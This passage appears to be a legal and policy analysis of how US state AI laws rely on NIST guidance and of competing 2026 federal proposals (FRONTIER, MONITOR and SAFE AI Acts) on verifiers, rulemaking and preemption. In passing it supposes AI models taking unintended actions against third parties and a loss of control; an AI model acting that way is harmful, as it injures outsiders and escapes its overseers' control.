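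Some federal politicians also oppose the state laws that cite federal guidance. In the week of the renaming, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that a Senate committee was trying to make federal broadband money conditional on states accepting a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. A month later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium.

### What a revision does to a state law

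The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. The clearest target is a category under Govern that prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. NIST could remove that category and still keep the entry under Measure on testing for bias.

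If a state law refers to the latest edition of the AI RMF and requires companies to have a program based on it, each deletion from the framework reduces their duty. If the law instead offers a defense or a presumption, each deletion lets a company keep the same protection with less work and leaves the state or an injured person with less to use against it. Additions have the opposite effects. Legislators in Texas or Washington State therefore have to follow federal politics to know what their state's law will require next year.

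The effect of NIST withdrawing a document altogether is less clear. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order under which NIST had written the Generative AI Profile, but the revocation did not withdraw the Profile. The defense in the Texas act refers to the Profile's "most recent version". If NIST withdrew the Profile without replacing it, a Texas court would have to decide whether that phrase means the last version NIST published or no longer refers to anything. The first reading is better, since companies will have built their reviews on that text. The Texas act also accepts nationally recognized frameworks, so a company could argue that the old Profile was still one.

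NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, addresses the subject of frontier safety laws more directly than either of those documents. It advises developers to work out how an attacker might misuse a model, protect the model from theft, and make sure they have managed the risk of misuse before release. The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, leaving the new administration to decide whether to finish it. A draft has no effect under a law like Ohio's, which counts only final revisions. The agency can therefore keep its most specific advice out of such a law by leaving it unfinished, without having to give a reason.

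### NIST's view of its guidance as law

NIST calls the AI RMF voluntary partly because Congress, in a 2020 statute, directed it to develop a "voluntary risk management framework". In an appendix, NIST says it wanted the framework to be, among other things, "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and "law- and regulation-agnostic". The second phrase means that the framework should be useful to organizations whatever laws apply to them. NIST did not write the framework for use as a legal requirement, but that is not an objection to a state making it mandatory.

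NIST also needs companies to speak openly with it. In 2014, Congress gave NIST a lasting role in cybersecurity frameworks and barred federal and state agencies from using information that companies shared with NIST for that work to regulate those companies. The rule protects the information but doesn't stop a state from making the resulting framework binding. If companies expect every suggestion in the next AI RMF to become a duty in several states, they will probably ask NIST for fewer and vaguer suggestions.

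### Testing criteria that nobody has published

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. When the Office of Rep. Lieu announced a bill to require a shutdown mechanism in AI systems, it said Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare, called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

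Meeting unpublished federal criteria would probably give a developer no legal benefit under the state laws now in force. Texas accepts other frameworks only if they are "recognized", and it would be hard to show that of a text the public has never seen. California, New York and Illinois may designate only federal documents that contain suitable standards for reporting incidents, and a procedure for testing models before release might not contain any. A developer could mention the federal tests in the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, but it could not describe criteria it had agreed to keep secret.

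SB 1047's March text is the closest case because it covered guidance "issued by" NIST without requiring publication. If NIST's Center had given its criteria privately to five companies, it would arguably have issued them. A sixth company could then have complained that it lacked notice, though the first five hardly could.

The criteria could matter more in a negligence suit. A developer whose model passed the government's tests would want the jury to know, and the injured person would want to know what the tests measured. If the government refused to say, a judge should be reluctant to admit the result, because the jury couldn't judge how much it proved.

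The White House has continued to set expectations for developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's SI Force gave developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Without a public standard, a state court would have the same difficulty with those audits.

### Three proposals for a federal regulator

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have had NIST's Center write voluntary guidelines and license the private organizations that audit large developers, with $100 million a year for three years, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Those two jobs conflict, because a company will tell an adviser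 things that it would keep from the office that licenses its auditors.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which followed in July, gives the regulatory work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and doesn't mention NIST. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline the same day, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act appeared at about the same time.

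The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, with details of the FRONTIER Act from its July text.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | Private verifiers that Commerce licenses | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | None for models; minimum contents for developers' frameworks | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards before internal or external use |
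| Power to stop a model | Emergency order for an imminent catastrophic risk | Refusal of approval | Commerce secretary can block release |
| State law | July text displaced state frontier laws; the revision leaves stronger ones in place | Leaves stronger laws in place | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The SAFE draft goes furthest. It would let NIST's Center require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, a plaintiff might not need to prove what a careful developer would have done, in which case NIST's guidance and competitors' practices would matter much less than they do in a negligence suit.

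### How the FRONTIER Act uses outside standards

The July text defines a "large" developer as one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer must publish a framework with information on how it "carries out" about ten tasks, including incorporating "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". Unlike the verb "approaches" in California's law, "carries out" implies that the developer incorporates some of them.

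The Under Secretary must also issue regulations on the minimum contents of these frameworks, covering each item on the list. The regulations could probably specify which edition of a NIST or ISO document developers must address, a choice California leaves to each company.

The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), describes frameworks as "conforming to" these minimum requirements. But section 4 of the July text, which contains the duty to publish a framework and the penalty for breaching that duty, does not expressly require a framework to meet the regulations. A court would probably treat the regulations as spelling out section 4, but a developer facing a penalty of up to $1 million a day would argue that it had done everything section 4 lists.

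Large developers must also hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. The auditor must use "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". This wording omits "standards" and so avoids the accountants' technical term that causes problems in the Illinois act, but it is even less definite.

Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The verifier does this at least every six months. To get a license, it must submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if technology makes the methods obsolete. Private bodies would thus write the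 tests for a public official to approve, which is close to the European arrangement.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test applies to the model as a whole, whereas Hand's formula in negligence law applies to one precaution at a time. A developer could therefore leave out a cheap and effective precaution as long as the model's benefits still outweighed its risk, and a model expected to cure diseases could carry a great deal of risk and still pass.

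A verifier can recommend corrections, and the developer must report within 14 days what it has done or plans to do about them. The July text sets no penalty for doing too little. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can order the developer to stop. Otherwise, the verifier's opinion puts pressure on the developer mostly because a redacted version is published.

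Informal guidance has its strongest effect in the bill's clause that protects verifiers from lawsuits. People injured in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct, and a verifier that followed the statute and the Under Secretary's "regulations, guidelines, or recommendations" could not be found to have committed it. Guidelines and recommendations need not go through public comment, so the Under Secretary could widen or narrow injured people's rights by posting a document online.

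Brightmoor, with $900 million in annual revenue, would be at most a large developer, so its auditor would ignore the competitors' biological-weapons test, as in Illinois. If the MONITOR Act covered a company of its size, Brightmoor would need approval before release and could be denied approval for lacking the test. Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators could run such a test themselves.

### Rulemaking instead of a reference

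A federal regulator could write the technical rules that states now borrow from NIST. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to follow the usual federal rulemaking procedure of publishing a proposal, taking comments from anyone, and explaining its final choice. A court could then strike down a rule that is arbitrary or goes beyond the statute.

These steps also protect a rule from being dropped without good reason. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that the government had not adequately explained why it was rescinding a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. NIST can delete a category from the AI RMF without such an explanation. A court would probably dismiss a lawsuit over the deletion, because courts generally review only agency actions that have legal consequences, and NIST's guidance has none unless another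 law creates them. A state law with a moving reference to the AI RMF would give the deletion legal consequences without making NIST's decision reviewable in court.

The main drawback is delay. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a temporary power to adopt existing private and federal standards without public comment, including exposure limits for some 400 chemicals. Most of the limits came from a list that an association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. In 1989 OSHA tried to update several hundred limits in one rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992) because the agency had not justified each limit separately. Most of the 1971 limits still apply. Between 1981 and 2010 OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard.

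The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue the main rules and requires a yearly review of the rules on frameworks. That deadline is very short for regulations that the largest technology companies will have strong reason to contest. Hashim and colleagues call timing the biggest problem with the SAFE draft, because most of its measures would begin only after 18 months.

The second drawback is the expertise required. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that a requirement for the Center to evaluate every frontier model is effective only to the extent that the Center has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. This argument is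 persuasive as long as the number stays near five and Congress funds salaries that can compete with the laboratories'.

A regulator may also come to see its work as the companies do, because they hold most of the information and employ most of the experts. A statute that relies on industry practice doesn't avoid this danger, since companies then set the standard directly. In a rulemaking, their comments are at least public, and the agency has to answer serious objections from everyone else.

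The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act could discourage the Commerce Department from publishing its methods. Before making the finding needed for a final order, the Commerce secretary must apply any relevant methods the department "has published" and attach the resulting technical assessment. If the department has published none, the secretary can skip this step. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could then no longer use export controls for that purpose. It used them on Anthropic's models, possibly for that reason.

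### The fight over preemption

The sponsors of the July bill wanted national rules to replace a patchwork of state ones. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's July summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as targets of the preemption clause. Developers would no longer have had to tell California or New York how they use standards. Laws that apply to everyone, such as negligence law, would have survived, and NIST's guidance would still have reached juries in negligence cases.

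The preemption clause drew most of the criticism. The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In a version of the story carried by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption made it worse than nothing. On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. After the July bill narrowed the clause, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected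 to it and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

Londono (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on a different federal proposal. He argues that a federal law helps consumers and industry only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. None of the three current bills meets that condition. Leaving "stronger" state laws in place also requires someone to decide which laws are stronger, which is difficult when one requires more disclosure and the other stricter audits.

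Supporters of private verification distrust detailed rules from any government. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers verifiers that compete and answer for results. The July bill's broad immunity for verifiers is hard to reconcile with making them answer for results.

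Anthropic has circulated its own draft. It would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators registered with Commerce would examine the companies and could be paid by them, and the law would preempt some state laws. Anthropic called these "sensible policies". Hashim replied in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The second criticism also applies in part to the FRONTIER Act's July text, because one clause makes emergency orders the only route.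 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have called for standards that keep people in control, but as far as is publicly known, they have not committed the company to any of the three bills.

By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
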